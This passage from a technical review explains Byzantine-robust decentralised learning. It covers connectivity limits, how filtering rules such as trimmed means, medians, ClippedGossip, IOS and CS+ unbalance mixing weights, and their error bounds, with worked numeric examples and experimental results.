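μ_2 = min [ Σ_(links) w_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)² ]

The minimum is over all ways to give the honest nodes values that are not all equal, and x̄ is the average of those values. The denominator measures how much the nodes disagree, and the numerator measures how much of that disagreement lies across links, where averaging can reduce it. A small μ_2 means the network can be split into parts that disagree strongly but have few links between them.

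With a weight of 1 on every link, 20 fully linked honest nodes have a μ_2 of 20. If the same 20 nodes form two fully linked groups of ten with one link between them, μ_2 is only about 0.17. Because every link has weight 1, the malicious weight b is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest node has. If that number is one, 2b = 2, which is far below 20 but far above 0.17.

Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm robust on a network if a single use reduces the honest nodes' average squared distance from the average of their starting values by at least a fixed percentage, whatever those values are. They prove that if 2b is at least μ_2, every algorithm fails to be robust on some network whose malicious weight is at most b and whose honest part has an algebraic connectivity of at least μ_2.

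The proof uses three groups of m nodes. Every node has links to all the others in its group and to k nodes in each of the other two. One group is malicious, but the honest nodes don't know which.

1. Suppose all nodes in group 1 hold the value x, group 2 also reports x, and group 3 reports a different value y. If group 3 is malicious, the honest nodes already agree on x. A robust algorithm must leave them there, because their distance from the average is zero and may not grow.
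2. Group 1 cannot tell this situation from one in which group 2 is malicious and group 3 is honest. It must therefore keep x in both.
3. Now let groups 1 and 2 be honest and hold x and y. The malicious group 3 reports x to group 1 and y to group 2. Each honest group sees one other group that agrees with it and one that does not, so by the previous step neither group moves.

The honest nodes still disagree as much as before, so the algorithm is not robust. Every link has weight 1, each honest node has k malicious neighbours, and the honest network has a μ_2 of 2k, so 2b exactly equals μ_2.

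The algorithm can fail even when every honest node has many honest neighbours. It still fails with m = 100 and k = 2, where each honest node has 101 honest neighbours and only two malicious ones. Of the honest neighbours, 99 belong to the node's own group and provide no information about the other groups that the node does not already receive directly.

The values that minimise the formula for μ_2 show where the honest network is easiest to split. In the spectral heterogeneity attack, malicious nodes push the honest nodes on the two sides of this split in opposite directions. Gaucher and colleagues criticise the dissensus attack for maximising disagreement only in the next round. They tested both attacks on two groups of 13 honest nodes, and the spectral heterogeneity attack did more damage against three of the four defences.

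Suppose a fully connected network has h honest and m malicious nodes, and every link has weight w. Then μ_2 is wh and b is wm, so the condition 2b < μ_2 becomes 2m < h. Malicious nodes must therefore make up less than a third of the network, the same threshold as in Lamport's Byzantine generals problem. With ten honest nodes, for example, there can be at most four malicious ones.

### Networks that do better than the limit

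The theorem shows that when 2b ≥ μ_2, each algorithm fails on some network with those values, so no guarantee that relies only on b and μ_2 can cover all such networks. A particular network may still have other features that allow an algorithm to succeed.

In the star with one malicious leaf, for example, a weight of 1 on every link gives the centre and the two honest leaves a μ_2 of 1, while 2b is 2. But if the honest nodes form a connected network, each honest leaf can rely on its only neighbour being honest. If each honest leaf moves a quarter of the way to the centre's value and the centre ignores everyone, one round reduces the honest nodes' squared distance from their starting average by at least 31%, whatever their starting values and whatever the malicious leaf sends.

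This satisfies the definition of robustness but is a poor way to average, because after many rounds all the honest nodes hold the centre's starting value. The definition only requires a single improvement, so an algorithm that meets it may still drift away from the average when nodes use it repeatedly.

An older, stricter definition of the problem requires the honest nodes to agree on a point within the region spanned by their starting values. According to Gaucher and colleagues, repeated local averaging cannot guarantee this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, where d is the number of parameters in the model and f the number of malicious nodes. For a model with a million parameters and one malicious node, that means more than a million nodes. Requiring only a smaller distance to the average avoids this dependence on the model's size.

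Sundaram and Gharesifard use a different measure of connectivity from μ_2, called r-robustness, which describes the network and not the algorithm. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its group. If every node ignores up to r − 1 neighbours, at least one node can still reach all the others through the remaining links. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) favours this condition over older ones based on the number of neighbours or separate paths, because it can provide the same protection with fewer links.

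The three-group network from the proof is also a borderline case by this measure. Nodes with k malicious neighbours may have to ignore up to 2k messages, k at each extreme, so the network needs to be (2k + 1)-robust. But a node in any of the three groups has exactly 2k neighbours outside its group, so the network falls short by one. However, r-robustness and μ_2 are not interchangeable. He and colleagues object that conditions that count links or paths cannot easily account for different weights and do not show how quickly the nodes will agree. Gaucher and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two measures as an open question.

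## How filtering out suspicious messages makes the weights uneven

The most obvious defence against malicious messages is to discard the ones that look wrong. This can unbalance weights that the nodes had set correctly, even if no malicious node is present.

Suppose three honest nodes are all linked to one another and every weight is 1/3. Node 2 has unusual data, so node 1's filter flags node 2's messages as suspicious. Node 1 discards them and adds their weight to the weight on its own value, while node 2 still gives node 1's messages a weight of 1/3.

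| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Node 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Node 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Column sum | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The rows still sum to one, so the nodes still reach agreement, but the columns no longer sum to one. The second column of p^T W = p^T gives p_2 = (p_2 + p_3)/3, so p_3 = 2p_2. The first column gives p_1 = p_2 + p_3. The stationary weights are therefore 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If node 2 starts at 12 and the others at 0, the nodes agree on 2 instead of the average, 4.

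A single filtered round is enough to cause a lasting error. If node 1 discards node 2's message only in the first round, the nodes' values change from 0, 12 and 0 to 0, 4 and 4. Their average falls from 4 to about 2.67, and later rounds with the correct weights keep it there.

The weights would stay balanced if node 2 also discarded node 1's messages in the same rounds and kept the weight, because the matrix would then be symmetric. Common filters don't coordinate discards between nodes, and node 2 cannot see which messages node 1 has used. A server can apply one filter to one set of messages and send everyone the same result. Without a server, each node filters the messages from its own neighbours, and the same value can be extreme in one neighbourhood and ordinary in another.

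### Trimmed means and medians

The trimmed mean treats each coordinate of the model, meaning each parameter, separately. Node i sorts the values it has received for that parameter, discards the q largest and the q smallest, and averages the rest with its own value:

x_i(new) = (x_i + sum of the values it keeps) / (d_i − 2q + 1)

Here q is an upper limit on the number of malicious neighbours. Suppose a node holds 2 and receives 1, 3, 5 and 100. With q = 1 it discards 1 and 100 and averages the remaining values with its own to get about 3.3, whereas the plain mean would be 22.2. A malicious value that survives the trimming must lie between honest ones, so it can do only limited damage. The method needs at least 2q neighbours, and a node with exactly 2q keeps only its own value.

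The coordinate-wise median goes further and keeps only one value for each parameter. The node sorts all the values, including its own, and takes the middle one, which is 3 in this example.

Neither rule uses the Metropolis weights. With q = 1, a node with four neighbours gives each value it keeps a weight of 1/3, while a node with three neighbours gives 1/2. Two neighbours with different degrees would therefore weight each other differently even if neither discarded the other's message.

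An attacker can also influence which honest messages the nodes discard. Suppose five honest nodes hold the values 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, which average 5.2. Each is linked to all the others and to one malicious node, and they use the trimmed mean with q = 1.

| What the malicious node always sends | Honest starting values that all other honest nodes discard | Value the honest nodes approach |
|---|---|---|
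| 100 | 2 | 6 |
| −100 | 9 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 2 and 9 | 5 |

When the malicious node sends 100, every honest node discards that value as the single highest. The highest honest value is therefore kept, while the lowest is still discarded. The node that started at 2 remains the lowest in every round, so its starting value has no weight in the result. If the attacker sends −100 instead, the node with the highest starting value loses its weight. Trimming still prevents a much worse outcome, since plain averaging would take all the honest nodes to 100 or −100.

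In training, the attacker can make this choice separately for each parameter and each receiver. Honest nodes with unusual data are most at risk, and the other nodes cannot replace their contribution.

Wu and colleagues tested both rules in the two-group experiment described earlier. The table gives the honest nodes' average accuracy when each had images of only one digit.

| What the malicious nodes send | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
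|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful (no attack) | 91.73% | 91.72% | 77.60% |
| A copy of a random honest neighbour's model | 91.66% | 87.21% | 81.03% |
| Values slightly off the honest average | 91.11% | 77.85% | 82.03% |
| The honest neighbours' average with its sign reversed | 48.99% | 72.02% | 74.55% |
| Messages that isolate each neighbour | 10.00% | 58.53% | 33.39% |

Copied models and small shifts barely affect plain averaging, but they reduce the trimmed mean's accuracy by about 4 and 14 percentage points respectively. Much of that loss probably comes from discarding honest values. Wu and colleagues point out that a node that allows for q malicious neighbours discards 2q values per parameter, at least q of them honest. We can probably learn little about this loss from the trimmed mean's good result without an attack, because the nodes had no malicious neighbours to allow for and may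 have trimmed nothing. The median does worse without an attack than under these two subtle attacks, which suggests that its own errors outweigh any the attacks add.

When all nodes had the same mix of digits, both rules reached at least 91% in every test except the one with reversed signs, where they reached 86% to 87%. Honest models are then so similar that it matters little which ones a node discards.

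### A separate matrix for every parameter

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) works through one round of trimming in detail. The attacker tampers with messages on some links, and these links may change from round to round. A malicious node is the special case in which the attacker always targets the same node's outgoing links.

Their example has five nodes, A to E, which trim with q = 1. For the first parameter, the nodes hold 7, 5, 4, 2 and 2 respectively. The attacker changes B's message to A from 5 to 3, and C's message to E from 4 to 6.

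| Node | Own value | Values received | Values discarded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 (forged, from B), 4 (C), 2 (D), 2 (E) | 4 (C), 2 (D) | 4 |
| B | 5 | 7 (A), 4 (C), 2 (D) | 7 (A), 2 (D) | 4.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 (A), 5 (B), 2 (E) | 7 (A), 2 (E) | 4.5 |
| D | 2 | 7 (A), 5 (B), 2 (E) | 7 (A), 2 (E) | 3.5 |
| E | 2 | 7 (A), 6 (forged, from C), 2 (D) | 7 (A), 2 (D) | 4 |

The filter keeps both forged values because they lie in the middle, and all ten values it discards are honest. All four of A's neighbours discard its true value. The average of the five nodes rises from 4 to 4.1.

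This round can be described as an average of honest values alone. A kept the forged 3 with a weight of 1/3, but 3 is halfway between the honest values 4 and 2 that A discarded, so the result is the same as if A had given 1/6 to C and 1/6 to D. This substitution always works if a node has at most q forged messages. If one of them survives, fewer than q are among the discarded values, so the values discarded at each end include at least one honest value, and the forged one lies between the two.

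Fang and colleagues use this idea to write the round as a row-stochastic matrix over true values. They also move half the weight of each surviving honest neighbour to discarded honest values in the same way, which helps their proof. The matrix isn't unique, as the column sums for two valid versions show:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matrix of Fang and colleagues | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
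| Substituting only for the forged values | 0.73 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Both versions give the same new values. No valid version can be doubly stochastic, because a doubly stochastic matrix would have kept the average at 4.

The matrix applies only to the first parameter. The forged message to A contains an 8 for the second parameter. If that is the highest value A receives, A discards B's message for that parameter but keeps it for the first. Each parameter can therefore have its own matrix and shares, and both can change every round.

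Shares that differ between parameters can do more harm than uneven shares that are the same for all parameters. Suppose the model has two parameters, one node's best model is (0, 0) and another's is (10, 10), and both have the quadratic error from earlier. With equal shares, training approaches (5, 5), where each node's error is 25. If the second node has a share of 0.2 for the first parameter and 0.8 for the second, training approaches (2, 8), where each node's error is 34. Both nodes are then worse off than they needed to be. This can't happen when the shares are the same for every parameter, because training then approaches a model that no other model improves on for every node.

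Fang and colleagues accept this limitation. They prove that trimming quickly brings the nodes to a region around the right answer if the network is well enough connected and the error functions are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The size of that region depends partly on how much the nodes' error functions differ, and the region shrinks to a point when the functions are all the same.

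### Measuring the imbalance

The matrices in that example describe one round exactly, but they change with the messages. Wu and colleagues use a fixed matrix instead and allow for some error. Let W now be a row-stochastic matrix over the N honest nodes, with zeros for nodes that have no link, and let x̄_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j be the average it would give node i. If A_i is the result that the filtering rule gives node i, the rule has the virtual mixing matrix W and the contraction constant ρ when

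‖A_i − x̄_i‖ ≤ ρ · max_j ‖x_j − x̄_i‖

holds at every honest node, whatever the malicious nodes send. The maximum is over node i and its honest neighbours. The constant ρ therefore limits the rule's error relative to the distance of the furthest honest model. If ρ is zero, the rule computes the weighted average of honest models exactly. The nodes never compute W themselves, since they don't know who is honest.

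A second number measures how far W is from being doubly stochastic:

χ² = (1/N) ‖W^T 1 − 1‖²

The vector W^T 1 lists the column sums, so χ² is the average squared difference between a column sum and one. For the four-node star with equal-neighbour weights, the column sums are 7/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, which gives

χ² = (1/4) · (9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 0.1875

In the triangle, if node 1 discards node 2's message in every round, χ² is about 0.074. In a star with 100 leaves and equal-neighbour weights, χ² is about 24.

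A rule can have several virtual mixing matrices, each with its own ρ, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to find the best pair of matrix and ρ. One-sided filtering may therefore appear as an uneven W, a larger ρ, or both. The choice of matrix can also change χ² substantially. The two matrices for the five-node round produce the same result, but their χ² values are about 0.010 and 0.086.

### What the imbalance adds to the training error

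Wu and colleagues use these two numbers to bound the error that remains after long training. They measure it by the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average error f at their average model x̄, which is zero at the best model. With suitably small steps, its average over many rounds is at most

C · (ρ²N + χ²) · (σ² + ζ² + (σ²/N) Σ_t H_t)

Here C is a constant, σ² bounds the noise in each node's gradients, and ζ² bounds the squared difference between any honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient. H_t is the honest nodes' average squared distance from x̄ in round t.

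The estimation error, ρ²N, arises because the rule fails to compute the intended average of honest models. The factor N is probably pessimistic, because the proof replaces the largest deviation among the nodes with the sum of all their deviations. The mixing error, χ², comes from uneven columns and remains even if the rule removes every malicious message. Both errors grow with the noise and with the differences between the nodes' data.

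The consensus error, Σ_t H_t, is the total disagreement between honest nodes over training. It makes the other two errors worse, and if it grows without limit, the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound identifies what can go wrong, but it is far too large to predict the actual error. In the earlier star example, which has no gradient noise, training approaches 4 instead of 2.5, so the average error has a gradient of 1.5 and a squared gradient of 2.25. The centre's best model is 10, so its gradient differs from the average by 7.5, which makes ζ² equal to 56.25. With the constant of 96 in the detailed version of the theorem, the mixing error alone allows a squared gradient of about 1,000, compared with the actual 2.25.

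The consensus error stays finite if

ρ < λ/(8√N)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when averaging with W brings the nodes together faster. This is a strict condition. For ten honest nodes that are all linked to one another with equal weights, λ is 1 and ρ must be below about 0.04. The trimmed mean can meet such a condition if malicious nodes are a small enough fraction of the network. The coordinate-wise median cannot, since Wu and colleagues find that its ρ is above 1 even when every node is linked to every other.

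### How the median can prevent agreement

An example from Wu and colleagues shows that the median can fail badly even without an attacker. Six honest nodes form two groups of three. Each node is linked to the other two in its group and to two in the other group. Nodes in the first group hold the value 0 and nodes in the second hold 10, and each node's value is already the best one for its own data.

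A node in the first group has three zeros from its own group, counting its own value, and two tens from the other group, so its median is 0. A node in the second group has three tens and two zeros, so its median is 10. Mixing the median with the node's own value makes no difference, because the two are equal. The gradients are also zero, so no node's value ever changes. The right answer is 5, but no node reaches it, because the other group's values are always in the minority and the median excludes them as outliers.

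A server would have avoided the disagreement by taking one median of all six values and sending it to every node. The separate medians fail because each node belongs to a local majority.

The trimmed mean with q = 1 works in this example. A node in the first group discards one 0 and one 10, then averages its own 0 with the remaining 0 and 10, which gives about 3.3. Nodes in the second group move to about 6.7. Each round cuts every node's distance from 5 to a third of its previous value, and by symmetry the average stays at 5. But if each node had only one neighbour in the other group, trimming would remove that neighbour's value every time, and the groups would stay at 0 and 10.

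This complete deadlock is a worst case. In the handwriting experiment without an attack, the honest nodes that used the median reached almost the same model, even though each had a different digit. Their low accuracy of 77.60% must therefore have come mostly from a poor shared model. Under the isolation attack, the nodes stayed far apart, and accuracy fell to 33.39%.

### How much uneven weights cost in an experiment

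To test the effect of uneven weights directly, Wu and colleagues built the octopus graph, a network in which nodes have different numbers of neighbours. It has ten honest and two malicious nodes, and each honest node again has MNIST images of one digit. They compared two pairs of rules. Centred clipping and self-centred clipping shorten messages that differ too much from a reference model, while FABA and IOS discard the models furthest from an average. Centred clipping and FABA have uneven virtual weights, while self-centred clipping and IOS have doubly stochastic ones.

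| What the malicious nodes send | Clipping, uneven | Clipping, doubly stochastic | Discarding, uneven | Discarding, doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful (no attack) | 89.26% | 90.19% | 89.26% | 90.19% |
| Random noise around the honest average | 89.17% | 90.16% | 89.26% | 90.21% |
| The honest average with its sign reversed | 32.20% | 32.24% | 89.26% | 90.21% |
| Messages that isolate each neighbour | 62.48% | 67.80% | 89.24% | 90.20% |
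| A copy of a random honest neighbour's model | 89.23% | 90.24% | 89.09% | 89.82% |
| Values slightly off the honest average | 89.14% | 90.10% | 88.87% | 89.49% |

Without an attack, doubly stochastic weights raise accuracy by 0.93 percentage points in both pairs. The share of misclassified images falls from 10.74% to 9.81%, so the nodes make about 9% fewer mistakes. This happens even though the nodes with doubly stochastic weights disagree with one another somewhat more at the end of training.

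The doubly stochastic rule does better in all twelve comparisons, but only by a small margin. The results have no error bars, and the comparisons all use the same network and dataset. How a rule handles malicious messages can matter far more. When the attacker reverses the sign of the honest average, both clipping rules lose about 57 percentage points, while both discarding rules lose nothing.

The identical accuracies without an attack suggest that the rules then clip or discard almost nothing. If so, the gap of 0.93 points mainly reflects the difference between equal-neighbour and Metropolis weights. It gives little information about the additional imbalance that arises when one honest node discards another's message, and no experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates that effect.

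Uneven shares may also do less harm on this task, because a classifier can still learn to recognise all ten digits when some count more than others during training. The nodes' data do not conflict as they do in the quadratic examples, where a better result for one node means a worse one for another. Wu and colleagues report no χ² for the octopus graph, so the result does not show how much a given imbalance lowers accuracy.

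### Effects on new data

A model may also perform worse on new data than on its training data, and this gap is called the generalisation error. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, bound it for strongly convex errors by analysing how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. An earlier bound for training with malicious nodes assumed that all gradients were limited in size, which hid the effect of differences in the data.

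If each of the N honest nodes has Z examples, most terms in the new bound shrink roughly in proportion to 1/(NZ). One does not shrink with more data:

C · (4ρ²N + χ²) · (σ² + ζ²)

Here ζ² measures the average difference between nodes rather than the maximum. The term contains the same estimation and mixing errors as the training bound. Ye and colleagues conclude that the generalisation error does not vanish even with unlimited data, and compare malicious messages to corrupted training examples.

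An upper bound can't support a conclusion this strong. If the model has a fixed number of parameters within a limited range, then with enough honest data, the training error of every possible model comes close to its error on new data, so the gap between the two must vanish whatever the malicious nodes send. Uneven weights can still leave the nodes with the wrong model, but with more data, its poor performance also shows up in the training error. Part of the extra term arises because the proof includes the remaining training error in its bound on the gap.

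Ye and colleagues also ask when honest nodes should cooperate at all. If their data come from the same source, a node with enough examples can train well alone, and cooperation exposes it to attack. If their data differ greatly and each node has few examples, a node that trains alone relies on examples that represent the overall data poorly.

Their experiments with MNIST fit this advice. In a random network of ten nodes, two of them malicious, the generalisation error of the trimmed mean and two other robust rules grew as the nodes' data became more different, and it was clearly larger than without malicious nodes. But when the data differed most, a node that trained alone had a much larger error than nodes that cooperated under attack. The experiments do not compare balanced and uneven versions of the same rule, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from the uneven weights.

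## Robust averaging rules that keep the agreed weights

Trimmed means and medians ignore the weights that neighbours have agreed on. Other rules keep these weights and limit how far each message can move a node. They treat averaging as a sum of pulls. Because a node's weights sum to one, plain averaging takes it to

x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)

where the sum runs over its neighbours. Each term is the pull of one neighbour, meaning the difference between the two models times the weight of the link. A robust rule shortens or removes the pulls of models that are too far away. If a node removes a pull completely, that neighbour's weight stays with the node's own model, as in the honest-only matrix H.

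With symmetric weights, two honest neighbours change each other's values by equal and opposite amounts, so the changes cancel in the honest average. They still cancel if both nodes shorten the difference between their values to the same length, but not if each node uses its own limit. Suppose two honest nodes hold 0 and 10 and their link has weight 1/6. If the first shortens the difference to 4 and the second to 7, the first value rises by 4/6 and the second falls by 7/6, so their sum falls by 1/2.

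The rules in this section therefore only approximate the result that the doubly stochastic matrix H would give. Honest messages that a node wrongly drops, or that two neighbours shorten by different amounts, still move the honest average, and the theorems only limit how far it moves.

A single limit for the whole network would avoid the unequal shortening, but Gaucher and colleagues (2024) analyse such a rule and find that it cannot guarantee agreement. Suppose one honest node holds 1, all other honest nodes hold 0, and every malicious node reports 0. Only the first node's links then connect different values. To be safe, the rule must restrict at least as many links as the attacker controls. If that is more than the first node's number of honest neighbours, the limit drops to zero and no node ever changes its value. The nodes would also have to coordinate the limit across the network. Practical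 rules therefore let each node set its own limit, even though this allows some drift.

The five honest nodes from the trimmed-mean example can illustrate three such rules. They hold 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, which average 5.2. Each is linked to the other four and to one malicious node, which sends 100. Every node has degree 5, so every Metropolis weight is 1/6. Plain averaging would move every honest node to 21 in one round, while H would move the node that holds 5 to 5.17.

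### ClippedGossip shortens each difference

In the ClippedGossip rule of He and colleagues, node i chooses a radius τ_i and processes each message as follows:

1. It subtracts its own model from the neighbour's model.
2. If the difference is longer than τ_i, it shortens it to length τ_i without changing its direction.
3. It multiplies the result by the agreed weight and adds it to its own model.

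In symbols,

x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_j W_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)

clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

However extreme their messages are, the malicious neighbours can together move node i by at most δ_i τ_i. A smaller radius strengthens this protection but also shortens more honest differences. The proof balances the two effects with the radius

τ_i = √( (1/δ_i) · Σ_(honest j) W_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² )

The node that holds 5 is at distances 3, 1, 1 and 4 from its honest neighbours. The squares sum to 27, and the weights of 1/6 cancel with δ_i = 1/6, so the radius is √27, or about 5.2. The node shortens the malicious difference from 95 to 5.2 and leaves the honest differences unchanged. Its new value is 5 + (−3 − 1 + 1 + 4 + 5.2)/6, or about 6.03.

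No real node can calculate this radius because, as Gaucher and colleagues point out, the sum runs over honest neighbours only, so the node would already have to know who is honest. In training, the formula also uses expected distances, which depend on the noise in the neighbours' gradients. In most of their experiments, He and colleagues used fixed radii. They also propose a rule based on a node's distances to its closest neighbours. They report that small changes in the radius made little difference, but their theorem does not cover these choices.

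*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) avoids the problem with a related rule that needs only the bound b. Each node first removes its most distant neighbours, up to a total weight of b, and uses its own model in their place. It then calculates a radius from the remaining neighbours and clips their differences. In the example, the node removes the 100, clips nothing and moves to 5.17, as it does with H. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the error bound depends on the most distant honest neighbour instead of a weighted average over all honest neighbours.

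If nobody knows b, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small value and raising it whenever training converges badly. This may work against a steady attack, but an attacker could wait until the nodes have settled on a low value before misbehaving.

### IOS repeatedly drops the farthest message

Iterative outlier scissor (IOS), the filtering rule of Wu and colleagues, measures distance from a weighted average of the messages instead of from the node's own model, though it never discards that model. Node i needs an estimate q_i of how many of its neighbours are malicious.

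1. It starts with its own model and all the messages it has received, each with its agreed weight.
2. It calculates their weighted average.
3. It drops the message farthest from that average.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has dropped q_i messages.
5. Its new model is the weighted average of what remains, with the weights scaled up to sum to one again.

An extreme message distorts the average from which the node measures distances, so the node recalculates the average after each removal. In the example, q_i is 1 and the first average is 21. The message 100 is farthest from that average, so every honest node drops it. The remaining five values average 5.2, and all honest nodes reach the correct answer in one round.

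The theorem requires q_i to be at least the true number of malicious neighbours. It also requires the q_i largest weights that a node gives to its neighbours to sum to less than 1/3. Write s_i for this sum. IOS then has H as its virtual mixing matrix, and its contraction constant satisfies

ρ ≤ max_i 12 s_i/(1 − 3s_i)

The matrix H is doubly stochastic, but the weights IOS uses may not be, even if every node drops exactly the malicious messages. On the four-node star with a malicious leaf 4, the centre drops leaf 4's message and scales its three remaining weights from 1/4 to 1/3. The honest leaves drop nothing and still give the centre 1/4. The same mismatch arose when leaf 4 left the star and only the centre updated its weights. If the nodes use these weights every round, the centre's share is again 3/11 and each honest leaf's is 4/11.

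The scaling in step 5 causes this imbalance. If the centre kept the dropped weight on its own model instead, as in remove-then-clip, the honest nodes would average with exactly the weights in H. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the difference from H is part of the estimation error ρ. On this star, s_i is 1/4 at the centre and the bound on ρ is 12, which is far too large to give a useful guarantee.

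### CS+ sets its radius from the malicious weight

Gaucher and colleagues describe many of these methods with one formula, which they call robust gossip:

x_i(new) = x_i + η F(differences, weights)

Here η is the communication step and F is a robust replacement for the weighted sum of the differences x_j − x_i. Any rule that approximates this sum well enough can serve as F. Its quality is a number k such that, whatever the malicious neighbours send,

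‖F − Σ_(honest j) W_ij (x_j − x_i)‖² ≤ k b · Σ_(honest j) W_ij ‖x_j − x_i‖²

A smaller k means a better approximation. No rule can guarantee a k below 1, because it would then exceed the general limit of 2b < μ_2.

CS+, their own choice of F, is a form of clipping whose radius needs only the bound b:

1. The node sorts its neighbours by their distance from its own model.
2. Starting with the most distant neighbour, it adds up their weights until the total reaches 2b. The distance of the neighbour at which this happens becomes the radius.
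3. It shortens all longer differences to this radius, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds them up.

The malicious neighbours have a total weight of at most b, so the honest neighbours at or beyond the radius must have a total weight of at least b. The total length of these honest neighbours' pulls is at least that of the malicious neighbours' clipped pulls.

In the example, b is 1/6, so 2b is the combined weight of two neighbours. The node that holds 5 sorts the distances to its neighbours (95, 4, 3, 1, 1) and takes the second largest, 4, as its radius. With η = 1, it moves to 5 + (−3 − 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/6, or about 5.83.

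CS+ achieves k = 2. An ideal version that knows which neighbours are honest achieves the optimum, k = 1. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any practical rule can match it. ClippedGossip fits the same formula with k = 4 if it uses the radius from its proof. Dropping the most distant neighbours, up to a total weight of b, also gives k = 4.

The table shows what happens to the honest average if all five nodes follow the same rule. ClippedGossip uses the radius from its proof. In the last two rows, the malicious node always sends 5, a middle value, to avoid standing out.

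| | Plain averaging | ClippedGossip | IOS | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious node sends 100: honest average after one round | 21 | 6.38 | 5.20 | 6.10 |
| Malicious node sends 100: final agreed value | 100 | 6.80 | 5.20 | 6.33 |
| Malicious node sends 5: honest average after one round | 5.17 | 5.17 | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| Malicious node sends 5: final agreed value | 5 | 5.17 | 4.58 | 5.01 |

The correct answer is 5.20 in every case. IOS removes the obvious attack, while the two clipping rules only shorten it. IOS does worse than CS+ against the hidden attack because it must still drop one message. Four nodes drop the honest 9, and the node that holds 9 drops the honest 2. CS+ only shortens such messages, so the average moves less.

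### How far the honest average can drift

Write V for the honest nodes' average squared distance from their average x̄. For one round of CS+, Gaucher and colleagues prove two bounds if 4b is at most μ_2 and η is at most 1/μ_max, where μ_max is now the largest eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian:

‖x̄(new) − x̄‖² ≤ 4bη V

(1/N) Σ_i ‖x_i(new) − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − η(μ_2 − 4b)) V

The first bound limits how far the average can drift, and the second limits the total error relative to the old average, including the drift. In the example, V is 5.36, μ_2 is 5/6 and η is 1, so the average can drift by at most 1.89 in one round. The attacker that sends 100 moves it by 0.90. The second bound guarantees that the total error falls by at least a sixth, and in the example the error falls by about 80%.

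Over many rounds the nodes come together, V shrinks and each new drift is smaller, but the drifts can add up. Let r = 4b/μ_2 and let γ = μ_2/μ_max, which is the spectral gap of the honest mixing matrix when η takes its largest permitted value. With that step size, the total drift satisfies

‖x̄(t) − x̄(0)‖² ≤ 4r/(γ(1 − r)²) · V(0)

for any number of rounds t, provided r is below 1. A poorly connected network has a small γ and allows more drift.

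This bound is weak when r is close to 1. In the example, r is 0.8 and γ is 1, so the honest average could drift by almost nine times the square root of V(0), the nodes' typical starting distance from the average. In the table, with a slightly smaller step, the attacker that sends 100 causes a drift of 1.13, about half the typical starting distance.

Guaranteeing that one round helps is therefore much easier than guaranteeing that many rounds do. On a fully connected network, the long-run bound ensures that the final error is smaller than the starting error only if r is below about 0.17, which allows up to about 4% of the nodes to be malicious. A sharper version of the bound in the same paper raises this limit to about 6%.

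The corresponding bounds for one round of ClippedGossip, from He and colleagues, are

‖x̄(new) − x̄‖² ≤ c² b V

(1/N) Σ_i ‖x_i(new) − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c√b)² V

Both hold for expected values and require a suitable radius. The constant c is unspecified. If γ is smaller than c√b, the theorem does not guarantee that the nodes get any closer.

For IOS, the drift bound follows from the definition of ρ. H preserves the honest average, so only the approximation errors can move it. In one round, they can move it by at most ρ times the largest distance between any honest node's ideal result under H and the honest models that node uses. In the example, ρ may be as large as 4 and this distance is 4.33, so the bound is about 17, although the honest values span only 7. The hidden attack moves the average by 0.52.

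All these bounds shrink to zero as the honest nodes reach agreement, so an attacker cannot move nodes that fully agree. But in training, the next gradient step separates their models again and gives the attacker another opportunity. The remaining error therefore depends on how much the nodes' data differ. For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues prove that the long-run squared gradient is of order bζ²/γ², if b is at most of order γ². Here ζ² measures the difference in data, averaged over the honest nodes. Halving the spectral gap γ quadruples this error.

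For IOS, H removes the mixing error χ² from Wu and colleagues' training bound but leaves the estimation error ρ²N. Gaucher and colleagues' guarantee for training with robust gossip improves if nodes average several times between gradient steps, but this requires more communication.

### How much malicious weight each rule tolerates

Gaucher and colleagues compare the conditions under which each method has a guarantee. The table applies these conditions to two honest networks in which every link has weight 1, so b is the number of malicious neighbours per honest node. The first network has 100 honest nodes, all linked to each other, and its μ_2 is 100. The second has two groups of 13 honest nodes. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to eight nodes in the other group, which gives a μ_2 of 16.

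| Method | Condition | Malicious neighbours, 100 fully linked nodes | Malicious neighbours, two groups of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit for such guarantees | 2b < μ_2 | 49 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ_2 | 24 | 3 |
| IOS | 8b√N ≤ μ_2 | 1 | 0 |
| ClippedGossip | cb ≤ γμ_2, with a large constant c | Depends on c | Depends on c |

On a fully connected network with equal weights, the condition for CS+ requires more than four honest nodes for each malicious one. CS+ therefore tolerates a malicious fraction below one fifth, compared with the general limit of one third. IOS tolerates a fraction of only about 1/(9√N), which shrinks as more honest nodes join.

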